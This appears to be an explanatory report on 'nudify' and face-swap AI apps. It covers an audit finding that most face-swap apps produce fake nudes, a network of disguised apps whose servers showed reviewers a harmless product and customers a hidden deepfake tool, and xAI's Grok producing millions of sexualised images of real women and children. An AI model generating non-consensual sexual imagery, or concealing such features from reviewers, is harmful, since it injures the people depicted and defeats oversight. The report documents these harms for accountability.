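The clearest change was in search. In April a customer could type "nudify" or "undress" into either store and find apps that did it, but by October the test accounts could not. Google said it had restricted related search terms as part of its response. All four October accounts belonged to a 13-year-old, so the test doesn't establish whether adults met the same blocks. The boy could also still find such apps under everyday names. Blocking a word works best against sellers who depend on customers searching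 for it, which sellers of dual-use apps never did.

Some apps stayed in the store or returned to it in a changed form. In its April searches of Google Play, the Tech Transparency Project found four apps from its January list. Three now refused to produce nudes but would still put a woman in a bikini. The fourth had no free features to test, and its lawyer said that Google had investigated it after the January report and found it "in full compliance with all Google Play policies". The developer of the dress-up app had released an Android update with stronger detection before the January report was published, though he said the iPhone version would take longer. These changes suggest that a developer can often add a basic filter within weeks, or even a day, of learning about the problem. The project's retests were too brief to show how well the filters would withstand a persistent user.

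The share of apps that Apple and Google removed fell over the year. In January it was more than half in each store. By late September the companies had removed at most 31 different apps from the October list, less than a quarter. They may have removed more before the report appeared three weeks later. But one would also expect a fall if the October list contained many general editors that the companies did not intend to remove.

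The Tech Transparency Project found that apps Apple and Google had removed from their stores still worked on its test phones. A removal stops new customers from getting the app through the store, but existing customers can keep uploading photographs for as long as the developer runs the server. Some of these apps had 10 million or more downloads, which seriously limits what a late removal can achieve.

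Sellers can also replace removed apps. Tsai quotes a WIRED investigation into a network of more than 400 apps and websites with hidden undressing features, whose operators had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens in a week. At that pace, they could replace 31 apps in about a week. Bans on advertisers have had similar problems. In a November letter to Meta, Senator Ron Wyden (2026) and two colleagues wrote that in 2025 Meta had banned a company apparently linked to the network, but that the company had kept trying to advertise by other means.

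The same three senators wrote to Apple and Google, questioning whether the companies can identify repeat offenders and monitor apps after approval (Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2026). Apple disputed the claim that teenagers can still get nudify apps from its store (MacDailyNews, *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store*, 2026). San Francisco's city attorney had already sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026).

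The Tech Transparency Project's three reports can't show whether removals sent customers to websites or to bots on the messaging service Telegram, because the project tested apps and did not track their users. To detect such a move, someone would have to compare traffic to undressing sites and bots before and after a large round of removals.

Some evidence suggests that sellers had not abandoned the stores after two rounds of publicity and removals. According to the senators' letter to Meta, in September 2026 the project identified 332 paid advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that contained apparent child sexual abuse material. Of these, 298 (about 90%) led to AI image and video apps that Apple or Google had approved for the App Store or Google Play. The project was looking for a particular kind of advertisement, so this proportion doesn't describe the whole market.

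## Face-swap apps that never mention nudity: an audit of 155 apps

The Tech Transparency Project's lists mixed apps sold for undressing people with apps sold for other purposes, so they don't show how often an ordinary image app can be misused this way. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) measured this for face-swap apps, which put the face from one photograph on the body in another. Developers sell these apps for jokes, memes and pictures with celebrities, but if the second photograph shows a nude body, the result is a fake nude of the person in the first.

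The researchers, from Cornell and Georgetown universities, wanted to know whether the apps would refuse. They assumed the user had no technical skill, supplied both photographs and used only the app's ordinary controls. They didn't try to get around any filters.

### From 420 search results to 155 apps

The researchers searched both stores for "face swap" and collected every result except advertisements. The paper's tables show 210 apps from each store, although its text sometimes gives 250 for Google Play. The researchers tried to test all 420 apps but had to exclude 265.

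| Reason for exclusion | Apps |
|---|---|
| No face-swap feature | 82 |
| User can upload a face but must choose a body from the developer's templates | 50 |
| Store page no longer available | 43 |
| App crashed or would not work | 38 |
| Swaps faces only in videos | 21 |
| Swaps faces only on live camera images | 10 |
| Swaps faces only within a group photograph | 2 |
| Other, such as not in English or too old for the test phone | 19 |

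None of the 50 template apps offered a nude template, but 22 had sexually suggestive ones, with labels such as "bikini". The Tech Transparency Project would probably have counted some of these as nudify apps. Daffalla and colleagues left the template apps out because their audit tested whether a user could put a chosen person's face on a chosen body.

### Four pairs of pictures

Each test used a picture of a clothed person for the face and a picture of a nude person for the body. The researchers prepared four pairs, showing a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned woman, a light-skinned man and a dark-skinned man. Earlier research had found that nudity-detection software performs differently depending on sex and skin tone.

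All eight pictures were AI-generated, and the researchers used reverse image search to reduce the risk that any of them showed a real person. They decided against openly licensed photographs because they judged that permission to alter a picture was not consent to a face swap. They also decided against paying models or sex workers, because someone short of money might agree reluctantly and because nobody could control what the app developers did with the uploads.

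If an app charged for face swaps, the researchers paid up to $20. When an app returned a vague error message, they repeated the swap with two clothed pictures. If that worked, they recorded the error as a refusal of the nude picture, and if it failed too, they excluded the app as broken. This method probably favours the apps slightly, since a temporary fault could count as a refusal.

| Result | App Store | Google Play | Both stores |
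|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (completed all four nude swaps) | 68 (80.0%) | 41 (58.6%) | 109 (70.3%) |
| Partially safe (completed one, two or three) | 7 (8.2%) | 9 (12.9%) | 16 (10.3%) |
| Safe (refused all four) | 10 (11.8%) | 20 (28.6%) | 30 (19.4%) |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

Some apps that failed warned users against uploading explicit pictures and then completed the swap anyway. One blurred the genitals in its output, but the researchers counted that as a successful swap because the body was still mostly nude.

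Nude face swaps are unusually easy for a developer to filter because the user has to upload a nude picture. The developer can check each upload with a nudity detector and reject any it flags. A general-purpose image model can produce a nude from a clothed photograph and a written request, so its provider has to judge the request or inspect the result. Thirty developers' apps blocked all four swaps, which suggests that most of the others had not tried to block them. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told the news site Indicator that the underlying models were not designed to avoid this use, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

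### What a listing check and a single test would catch

None of the 155 listings mentioned nudification, so a reviewer who checked every listing for it would have missed all 125 apps that completed at least one nude swap.

If the reviewer instead ran only one test on each app, using the light-skinned woman's pair, it would catch all 109 unsafe apps, because they completed every swap. It would also catch the four of the 16 partially safe apps that completed this swap, but miss the 12 that refused it. The single test would therefore catch 113 of the 125 apps, or 90%. Readers can do the same calculation for other tests using the paper's breakdown of the partially safe apps.

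| Check | Caught, out of 125 | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the listing for any mention of nudification | 0 | 125 |
| Light-skinned woman's pair | 113 | 12 |
| Light-skinned man's pair | 115 | 10 |
| Dark-skinned woman's pair | 116 | 9 |
| Dark-skinned man's pair | 117 | 8 |
| Both dark-skinned pairs | 122 | 3 |
| All four pairs | 125 | 0 |

Most of the failing apps had no working filter, so the choice of picture makes little difference. Checking the purpose stated in their listings identifies none of these apps, while even a crude test of their safeguards finds most of them.

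The last row is perfect only because the researchers defined failure by those same four tests. An app that refused all four swaps might still have accepted a fifth. If the tests are independent, an app whose filter misses one nude picture in ten has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of passing all four. A reviewer would need 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing that filter fail, and about 30,000 for a filter that misses one in 10,000. A reviewer can therefore find a missing filter by hand in minutes, but measuring how well a good one works requires automated testing.

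Half of the partially safe apps (eight) failed only on pictures of dark-skinned people, a pattern that Daffalla and colleagues compare to skin-tone bias in deepfake detectors. The evidence for bias here is weak. Three apps failed only on light-skinned people, and if both kinds of failure were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The audit also used only one pair of pictures for each combination of sex and skin tone, so pose or lighting could have caused the difference. A store should still test with varied pictures, since the extra uploads take little work.

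The audit cost $1,057 in subscriptions, about $7 for each app tested. Apple and Google could avoid this expense because they can require developers to give reviewers free access to paid features. Staff time would cost more, but even at half an hour per app, one person could test 155 apps in about two working weeks.

Outside testers have to pay to test many of these apps. Of the 109 unsafe apps, 61 charged for face swaps, compared with nine of the 30 safe ones. The Tech Transparency Project used only free features in January, so it could not have completed this test on those 61.

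### Popularity, advertised purpose and terms of service

Daffalla and colleagues checked several signs that a store with too many apps to test might use instead to spot dangerous ones. None was significantly associated with an app's safety.

The researchers thought that popular apps might be safer because stores watch them more closely, or that unsafe apps might attract more customers. They found no significant relationship between safety and the number of installs on Google Play or the number of ratings on the App Store. However, the App Store result was close to significance, with a p-value of about 0.06 (calculated from the published statistic), and it covered only 65 of the 85 apps, so a larger sample might find a link there. The same product was the most popular app in both stores, with more than 100 million Android installs, and both versions were only partially safe.

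An app's advertised purpose was not a useful guide either. The researchers grouped the listings by advertised use, and an app could belong to more than one group.

| Use promoted in the listing | Apps | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping faces with celebrities | 63 | 50 (79%) |
| Swapping faces with friends or family | 45 | 33 (73%) |
| Entertainment and creative use | 38 | 27 (71%) |
| No clear use | 23 | 13 (57%) |

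The differences were not statistically significant. Even if the highest figure reflects a real tendency, a store that tested only the apps promoting celebrity swaps would miss 59 of the 109 unsafe apps. Two apps offered face swaps without mentioning them in their descriptions, so searching descriptions for "face swap" would not have found every app that needed testing.

Better evidence of an app's purpose may lie outside its store page. One app's tutorial encouraged users to put their face wherever they dared and added "we won't judge", which a reviewer would have seen only by opening the app. According to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026), which reproduces part of Indicator's report on the audit, many face-swap developers keep their store descriptions tame but advertise on pornography sites and social media to people who want fake nudes. 404 Media's *Apple's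 Huge Dual Use Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes one such app, which a reporter found through an advertisement on Reddit. Sellers of spying apps have also promoted abusive uses outside their listings. Daffalla and colleagues didn't collect advertisements, so it is unclear how many of the 125 apps a reviewer could have caught by checking them.

The terms of service were no better as a guide. The researchers found terms for 106 of the 155 apps and coded them with the help of a language model, after checking its answers against their own. Only 17 apps specifically prohibited harmful uses of their AI features, while 38 required users to get consent from the people in their pictures and 86 prohibited intellectual property infringement. None of these provisions was associated with having a filter. Of the 109 unsafe apps, 36 prohibited obscene or sexually explicit content in their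 terms but produced nude images in all four tests.

In their privacy policies, the developers of 81 apps disclosed that they sent face images to remote servers, while the developers of only 17 said that processing stayed on the user's phone. The researchers had expected developers to process images on the phone, which might reduce their legal exposure. Most of the developers who disclosed where they process images therefore receive the pictures and could screen them by adding a filter on the server, without waiting for customers to install an update.

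### Apple and Google compared

Unsafe apps made up 80% of those audited on the App Store and 58.6% of those on Google Play. If the store made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one of every 80 samples (p = 0.012).

Daffalla and colleagues suggest that the stores' rules may explain the difference. At the time, Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy required AI apps to block prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule for generative AI. Google says in a separate explanation that the policy covers apps that turn one image into another, and lists "non-consensual deepfake sexual material" as a violation.

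The rule helped little, if at all. Of the 70 Android apps, 50 (71%) completed at least one nude swap. The researchers write in an appendix that neither company explicitly forbids apps that can be used to make nude images with AI. It's true that neither bans apps solely for having that capability, but offering an app on Google Play with no nudity filter seems hard to reconcile with a duty to prevent such images.

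Other differences between the stores could have contributed. The search results came from different ranking systems, and the developers may have been different. The statistical test treats every app as independent, although at least one product was in both stores. Before testing began, 27 Android listings and 16 App Store listings had disappeared. If Google had been removing unsafe apps during that time, the remaining ones would look safer even if no developer had added a filter.

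The audit appeared in May 2026, before Apple extended its moderation duties to AI image apps in October. If the missing rule explains the difference between the stores, a repeat audit should find the App Store closer to Google Play. The comparison would be imperfect because Google has also acted since May. In August, *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026), written by a senior safety director at Google, warned developers about the rise of AI-made non-consensual intimate images.

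### What the percentages cover

The 70% figure applies only to English-language apps that appeared in a search for "face swap", worked on the test devices, and let users combine two pictures of their own, not to all image apps. Of the original 420, the researchers showed that 125, or 30%, would make at least one fake nude, but they did not test the other apps they excluded. They think their count of unsafe apps is probably too low because they left out video and live face swaps. Testing those could raise or lower the percentage.

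The AI-generated pictures may also have affected the results, because an app that detects that they are artificial might treat them more strictly or more leniently than real photographs. The results cover a single period, and some developers may have added or removed filters since then.

Even so, the unsafe apps had almost 60 million combined downloads on Google Play, according to the report reproduced by beSpacific. The report also estimates that the ten highest-grossing apps still on the App Store in late May had earned more than $186,000 in the previous month. Both figures include ordinary use, as do the Tech Transparency Project's totals.

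### Websites that advertise undressing

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) studied services openly advertised for nudification. They found 24 websites through campaign groups' lists and articles recommending such tools, and examined the 20 that still worked in July 2024. They recorded what each site offered, from its landing page to account deletion. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so they didn't verify that the advertised features worked.

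Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Eighteen advertised an AI tool for undressing a person in a photograph, and nine offered to place the person in a sexual scene. The wording varied, but phrases such as "AI undressing" recurred often enough that the researchers thought software could use them to identify abusive sites. A purpose test would work well on these services because they have to tell customers what they sell. It would not catch the face-swap apps, whose descriptions contain no such phrases.

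Half of the openly sexual websites mentioned that users needed the pictured person's consent, compared with about a quarter of the face-swap apps, but the researchers found no website that verified it. A written consent requirement is poor evidence of a safe product, because a developer can add one without changing anything else.

An app store can't remove a website, but Apple and Google have some influence over these sites because 12 of the 20 let users sign in with a Google account and three with an Apple account. Gibson and colleagues list sign-in providers, payment processors and search engines among the companies that could withdraw support. Payment companies may have less influence than they appear to. Eight sites accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards, but 17 took cryptocurrency, and five of those took nothing else.

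Images cost an average of 31 cents each on the lowest paid plan. Five sites also sold access to their models through a programming interface, for $20 to $299, so that other sellers could offer the same service under their own names. If one of those sellers were removed, the supplier could find another.

### What the auditors want changed

Daffalla and colleagues think Apple and Google are better placed than American lawmakers to deal with dual-use apps. US law generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users create. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove reported non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, but the researchers think it applies to platforms where people share images, and probably not to app stores or the apps they tested. A law requiring filters could face a free-speech challenge and might be hard to enforce abroad, since only three of the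 70 Android apps had developers based in the United States.

They therefore want both stores to ban AI image apps that lack safeguards against nudity, and to test a sample of apps periodically. They recommend that developers add nudity filters and warn users about the consequences of misuse. They also suggest that lawyers sue developers who have no safeguards and whose marketing or design encourages abuse, arguing that these developers contribute to the illegal images and should lose their immunity.

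Store employees may hesitate to run these tests because they would have to upload nude pictures and create fake ones. The researchers ask lawmakers to protect good-faith testers who use AI-generated pictures from possible liability under the Take It Down Act. Without that protection, a company's lawyers might prefer its reviewers to only read listings.

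## Apps that showed reviewers a different product

The face-swap audit worked because the researchers got the same apps as every other customer. Such a test fails if a developer can show one product to testers and another to buyers. On 2 November 2026 the magazine WIRED exposed a network of more than 400 linked apps and domains that worked this way. The apps looked like everyday services such as pet portraits, language lessons and fitness coaching, but under certain conditions they opened a tool that made sexual deepfakes from a customer's photographs. AI Forensics, a nonprofit research organisation, had traced the network and described it in its own report, *Advertised by Design*.

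### Two versions behind one listing

Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, analyzed the code of the apps and their websites. Tsai quotes WIRED's article, in which Bouchaud explains that each newly installed app contacted the developer's server, and the server's reply determined whether the app showed the ordinary version or the explicit one. The explicit version was a web page that opened inside the app. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) draws on the AI Forensics report to describe one of the apps, which was offered on Google Play as a hairstyle and outfit editor. Some users got that editor, and others got a second interface for making sexual images.

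When a server chooses which version to show according to who is asking, a reviewer and a customer can run the same build and see different products. More testing wouldn't necessarily have helped. Repeated tests can expose a filter that sometimes fails, because each attempt is another chance to get through. But a reviewer who gets the harmless version on the first test will probably get it on later tests too.

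Apple describes the deception a little differently. Its spokesman Adam Dema told WIRED that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them", and that the developers later replaced the content of the website each app loads, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*. If that is all that happened, a reviewer who reopened the app after the change would have found the pornography. In Bouchaud's account, the two versions exist at the same time, so a second review could miss it too. Both accounts may be right, for different apps or at different times. But if the explicit version was already on the server during review, the app was already breaking Apple's ban on hidden features when it appeared to comply.

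Sellers were disguising their listings long before the 2026 network. The Japan Times (2021) described an app whose store page offered to show users acting in a film or to swap their faces with a friend's or a celebrity's, while its advertisements on dozens of adult sites promised deepfake pornography. A reviewer who saw those advertisements would have known what to test for, but the operator of the 2026 network disguised the product as well as the listing.

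### How large the network was

Bouchaud used domain registrations to date the network. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026), a summary of WIRED's findings, reports that the apps began to appear in late 2025 and surged in spring 2026, when the operator at one point registered about 30 app websites a week. The main figures come from several counts.

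| Measure | Number | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| App records tied to the network | 444 | AI Forensics |
| Linked domains | Almost 500 | Infoblox, a security firm |
| Apps still on sale on 11 September 2026 | 27 on Google Play, 21 on the App Store | AI Forensics |
| Downloads of those 27 Google Play apps | More than 350,000 | AI Forensics |
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms since January 2026 that fit the network's pattern | More than 84,000 | AI Forensics |
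| Apps removed by Apple after WIRED's inquiry | 19 | Apple |
| Apps blocked by Meta from advertising | 209 | Meta |

No one has shown that all 444 apps were on sale at the same time. On 11 September, at most 48 were on sale, or about one in nine. Apple and Google may have removed the rest, the operator may have withdrawn them, or some may never have reached a store. If Apple and Google removed most of them, they were catching these apps fairly often, and the operator was replacing them fast enough to stay in business.

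The 27 disguised apps on Google Play had about 350,000 downloads in total, an average of 13,000 each, while the apps on the Tech Transparency Project's January list averaged 11 million. Ordinary-looking apps with no hidden interface therefore reached far more people. Disguised apps probably miss most of the store's own traffic, since people looking for an undressing app don't search for pet portraits. The comparison has two weaknesses, though. The 350,000 figure leaves out the App Store and every app that had gone by September. Also, a person who installs an app after watching a pornographic advertisement for it probably wants what the advertisement showed, while most people who install a popular photo editor want to edit photos.

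### Advertising, payment and the company behind it

The operator found customers through video advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that linked to the apps' pages in the two stores. Many of the advertisements contained explicit deepfakes. Bouchaud says they ran under fake payer names. Meta says that in 2025 it banned the company apparently behind the network from advertising, after the company ignored a cease-and-desist letter. AI Forensics counted 84,000 advertisements, all from after that ban.

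Meta's numbers are hard to compare with AI Forensics' count. When WIRED gave Meta the domains, the company linked them to just over 3,000 advertisements and said it had already removed two-thirds of those. AI Forensics had searched more broadly, looking in Meta's advertising library for similar wording and other shared features. That method could include some unrelated advertisements, but it would also find ones pointing to domains missing from WIRED's list. Meta later reported acting against 11,600 advertising accounts and more than 4,700 business pages. Similar advertisements and apps were still appearing as WIRED finished its reporting, according to *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026).

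Customers could pay with Apple Pay and Google Pay. The pet-portrait app sold 130 coins for about $4 to turn animals into human-like characters, and its hidden interface sold a second currency for sexual images and videos. Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, told WIRED that the technology companies should explain where the money went. Sellers without an app can also take payments through the stores. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most of the Telegram bots that make these images, and some of the websites, accept Telegram Stars, a currency sold through the App Store and Google Play.

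WIRED concluded from the domains and the way the services operated that Chinese developers and KeLing Technology Limited, a company registered in Hong Kong, appeared to run the network. Nobody replied when WIRED wrote to email addresses linked to the company, and the public connections between KeLing and the tools seemed to disappear afterward. This is good evidence that somebody with access to the pages showing those connections wanted them hidden, but it doesn't establish who owned the company or kept the profits.

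A single operator behind hundreds of apps would fit what ISD found among undressing websites, many of which belong to a few connected groups that share hosting and branding. Removing such apps one at a time does their operator little harm. Identifying the operator and closing all its accounts would hurt it much more, but the store would have to look for links between apps that appear to come from different developers.

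### What outsiders saw that the stores missed

The researchers found the network by following links from the advertisements, examining the apps, and then using settings the websites shared to find the others. A reviewer looking at one submission has no particular reason to compare it with 400 more.

There were public warning signs. In summer 2026, Greece Fact Check's *From Facebook to Google Play* (2026) described Facebook advertisements across Europe that used nudity to promote AI apps. It is unknown whether any of those apps belonged to this network, but the route from advertisement to store was the same. Patel reports that a customer wrote in a review on Google's own site that one of the network's most popular apps, with more than 100,000 downloads, contained templates for making child sexual abuse material and did not check users' ages. Many of the network's apps were rated for all ages.

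The evidence was also split between companies. Meta had the advertisements, while Apple and Google had the apps and the developer accounts. In June 2025 Meta said it would share the web addresses of such services with other technology companies, according to 林. But Apple removed the 19 apps only after WIRED sent it the network's domains. Google had already removed most of the apps it carried when WIRED contacted it, but it didn't answer WIRED's questions, so it's unclear whether its own systems found them or somebody reported them.

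Bot Mutiny reports that Apple says it suspended tens of thousands of apps for bait-and-switch over the past year. Even if that means only 20,000, it is about 55 a day. Evidently the conduct is routine and Apple has some way of catching it after approval. But the total covers every kind of bait-and-switch, and Apple gave no figure for how long the apps had been on sale before suspension. That delay matters more than the number of suspensions for a tool like this one, because a customer can make and share an image within minutes.

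App-store staff could use many of the researchers' methods. They could start with a developer's advertisements, use ordinary customer accounts, and check apps again at intervals after approval. When they found a disguised app, they could search the store for others that load content from the same domains. With 30 new websites appearing each week, a list of domains would soon go out of date, but each search would still find the apps already in the store.

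### Account terminations and honest developers

In response to the network, Apple says it checks every app beforehand and removes those whose developers change them later. Tsai's view that review can police such deception only after the fact is fairly close to Apple's, since Apple itself says these apps passed review. They disagree about whether tougher rules will help. Developers who break Guideline 2.5.19 risk expulsion, which should deter someone with years of work in one account, but an operator who treats apps and accounts as disposable has much less to lose.

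*The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing* (Tsai, 2026) excerpts an essay by Lex Friedman, who argues that review works best on developers who are already trying to follow the rules. A determined cheat can change an app from the server the day after approval, while an honest developer waits in a slow queue for permission to fix a bug. Friedman suggests a programme for trusted developers, which would give reviewers more time for likelier offenders. Trusted accounts would then be worth stealing or buying, so Apple would still have to check their apps from time to time.

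Phillip Shoemaker, the former head of App Review, makes a more serious complaint, that Apple now terminates honest developers under section 3.2(f) of its developer agreement, which covers dishonest or fraudulent conduct. In posts that Tsai quotes, he writes that in his time a separate fraud team issued these terminations, and only for real fraud, such as stolen payments or manipulated ratings. Since about mid-2026, he has seen App Review issue them itself, with no apparent oversight. Reviewers irritated by a developer's tenth resubmission would then also decide whether that developer was dishonest. In one case, he says, Apple's letter to the developer of an AI photo app named no app, build, date or screenshot.

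Other developers tell similar stories, some much older than the nudify problem. *Developer Accounts Removed* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Viktor Seraleev, whose account Apple closed in 2023 under the same clause. Seraleev believes somebody bought fake reviews for his company's apps to get the company banned. Apple rejected his appeal and told him the decision was final. Another developer in the same post says he used his account only to read documentation and download programming resources, and had never submitted an app. Digital Will sued Apple over a termination notice that, it alleges, described no specific misconduct. According to the notice, quoted in Tsai's *Digital Will Sues Apple Over Developer Account Termination*, the company had 14 days to appeal and had to explain thoroughly the issues Apple had identified.

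These accounts are one-sided, and a real fraudster would write much the same thing. Zac Wood's case is better evidence because Apple changed its mind. In 2020 Apple threatened to terminate his account and told him its decision on his appeal was final. After he went to the press, it approved his app and withdrew the threat. Other developers had copied the app many times, and Apple had missed that his was the original (Tsai, 2020).

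A handful of cases can't show how often Apple terminates accounts by mistake. But Apple terminated more than 193,000 accounts for fraud and abuse in 2025, so a 1% error rate would mean more than 1,900 wrongful terminations that year.

Moving the decision back to a fraud team might not be enough. In an earlier post, reported in mobilegamer.biz's *App Store fraud crackdown wrongly nukes accounts and withholds millions from devs*, Shoemaker blamed automated fraud detection for wrongful terminations. He alleged that some marketing agencies run fake campaigns for a competitor's app so that Apple will ban it. He also said he had written to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and got no reply. Apple doesn't appear to have publicly answered either set of accusations.

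Apple has an understandable reason to say little in these letters, because a cheat who learns how Apple caught him can avoid detection next time. That reason is weaker for bait-and-switch than for most fraud. A rival can buy fake reviews for another developer's app, but a hidden interface normally has to come from a server that the app's developer chose. Apple could send the developer a dated screenshot of the prohibited screen and name the build that displayed it, without revealing how its staff reached that screen. This would help an honest developer fix the problem if his website had been hacked or a supplier had changed something, while telling a dishonest one only that Apple had seen the screen.

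### Approving a service that can change

Friedman's point applies whether or not the hidden tool is pornographic. It covers any app that gets its features or content from a server, as most AI image apps do. For a customer, approval of such an app is evidence only of what one reviewer received from the server on one day.

The product can also change without anyone lying. When a developer rents an image model, the provider may release a new version with a looser filter or change which requests it blocks. The developer of the small chat app built on Grok said he had no idea that it could produce such pictures. If he was telling the truth, he had nothing to disclose to Apple, and a ban on hidden features doesn't cover his case.

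A store can more easily approve an app once if the whole model ships inside it, because changing the model requires an update, which the store reviews. With a hosted model, the store would have to repeat its tests for as long as the app stays on sale, and would still see only samples of the output. The company running the model receives every request, so it is better placed to notice a change.

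## Grok: a general-purpose tool that stayed in the stores

Apple and Google had only one company to deal with over Grok, because xAI ran the image model, published the Grok app and owned the social network X. People could use the image tool through Grok's public account on X, in the Grok app or on Grok's website. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, users made very large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and children with it, and many of the pictures appeared on X. Apple privately threatened to remove the Grok app, but both stores still carried it in December 2026.

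### The images and the complaints

xAI was already offering sexual material as a feature. It had launched a "spicy" mode in August 2025, according to UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026), a letter to Google from a feminist campaign group and 27 other organisations. In late December, X users began asking Grok's account to undress people in photographs, and the account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for the New York Times, report that interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over the nine days to 8 January the account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

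On X, Grok usually refused to make nudes but would put the person in a photograph into revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. People made worse pictures on Grok's website, according to WIRED and heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*. In *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation described topless images of girls on a dark-web forum, whose users said the images came from Grok.

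The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, describes a 23-year-old student who found on New Year's Day that strangers had used Grok to put her in a bikini. She reported the images to X and never got a response. A performance artist told Bloomberg that blocking Grok made no difference. Apple's guideline 1.2 requires developers to answer reports promptly and let users block abusers. X seems to have been breaking this rule, and a reviewer could have checked that from an ordinary account.

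Musk said that X would punish users who made illegal content, which put the responsibility on them and left the tool running. But a filter was feasible; when Bloomberg asked about ChatGPT, the chatbot replied that it couldn't edit photographs of real people into sexualised clothing.

### How many images

The best-known figure comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who examined what Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed somebody. The New York Times, AI Forensics, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, also classified Grok's images. AI Forensics published its results in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and The Decoder reported the Center's in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

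| Who counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Analysed more than 20,000 images; published 5 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Genevieve Oh | Analysed one day's posts, 5–6 January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| New York Times | Used two AI models to sort 525,000 images from 1–7 January and checked a selection by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
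| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children |

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* gives Oh's 6,700 as a maximum, but it was an hourly average for a single day. The two later totals imply higher averages, about 8,300 an hour for the Times and 11,400 for the Center. Oh may have used a narrower definition or collected fewer of the posts. She calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share held on the day she studied, she counted about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, while the Times total for all images works out at more than 20,000 an hour.

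Oh's comparison with other sites is more useful than the hourly figure. The five other leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 new ones an hour. Bloomberg's wording allows this to be the figure for each site, in which case Grok's account was producing about 17 times as many as all five together. UltraViolet and heise online take it as the combined figure, which makes the ratio about 85. UltraViolet also quotes an estimate by the analysis firm Copyleaks of roughly one non-consensual image a minute, less than a hundredth of Oh's rate, and doesn't explain the difference.

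The other three studies agree more closely than their headline percentages suggest. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so about 43% of its images showed a woman dressed that way, close to the Times' 41%. The Center's 65% is higher partly because the Center included men and children and counted swimwear as sexual.

The Center's estimate for children rests on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could add to that uncertainty. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech, so neither is a neutral judge of the other. However, the Times independently reached a total in the millions.

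These totals count sexualised images, not non-consensual intimate images or victims. The Center didn't assess consent, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, and some pictures may have shown nobody real. One woman could also appear in dozens of images, so the image count doesn't support Sherman's statement that Grok sexualised an estimated 3.5 million people.

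The totals also leave out everything users made privately in the Grok app or on its website. Nobody outside xAI can therefore say how many such images the app produced before or after Apple intervened, even though Apple's dispute with xAI came to be mainly about the app.

### The senators' letter and Apple's reply

On 9 January Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until the violations were fixed, according to Reuters' *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026). MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) reports that they wanted an answer by 23 January. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Wyden's office, quotes their warning that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, made in public and in court,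 that their stores are safer than direct downloads. The argument was shrewd because Apple relies on those claims to defend its control of the iPhone.

Apple replied by letter on 30 January. The letter stayed private until NBC News obtained it in April. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes it at length.

Apple says it contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. It had found that both apps violated its guidelines, and it told the developers to produce a plan for better content moderation. They submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough". They then submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not, so it rejected the Grok version and warned that it could remove the app if the developer didn't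 make further changes. After more discussion and changes, Apple found that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

As with the undressing apps, Apple acted after outsiders had found the problem. The quoted passages don't include dates for the separate steps or a measure of what "substantially" meant. They also don't show how many test requests Apple ran, which may have been a handful or thousands.

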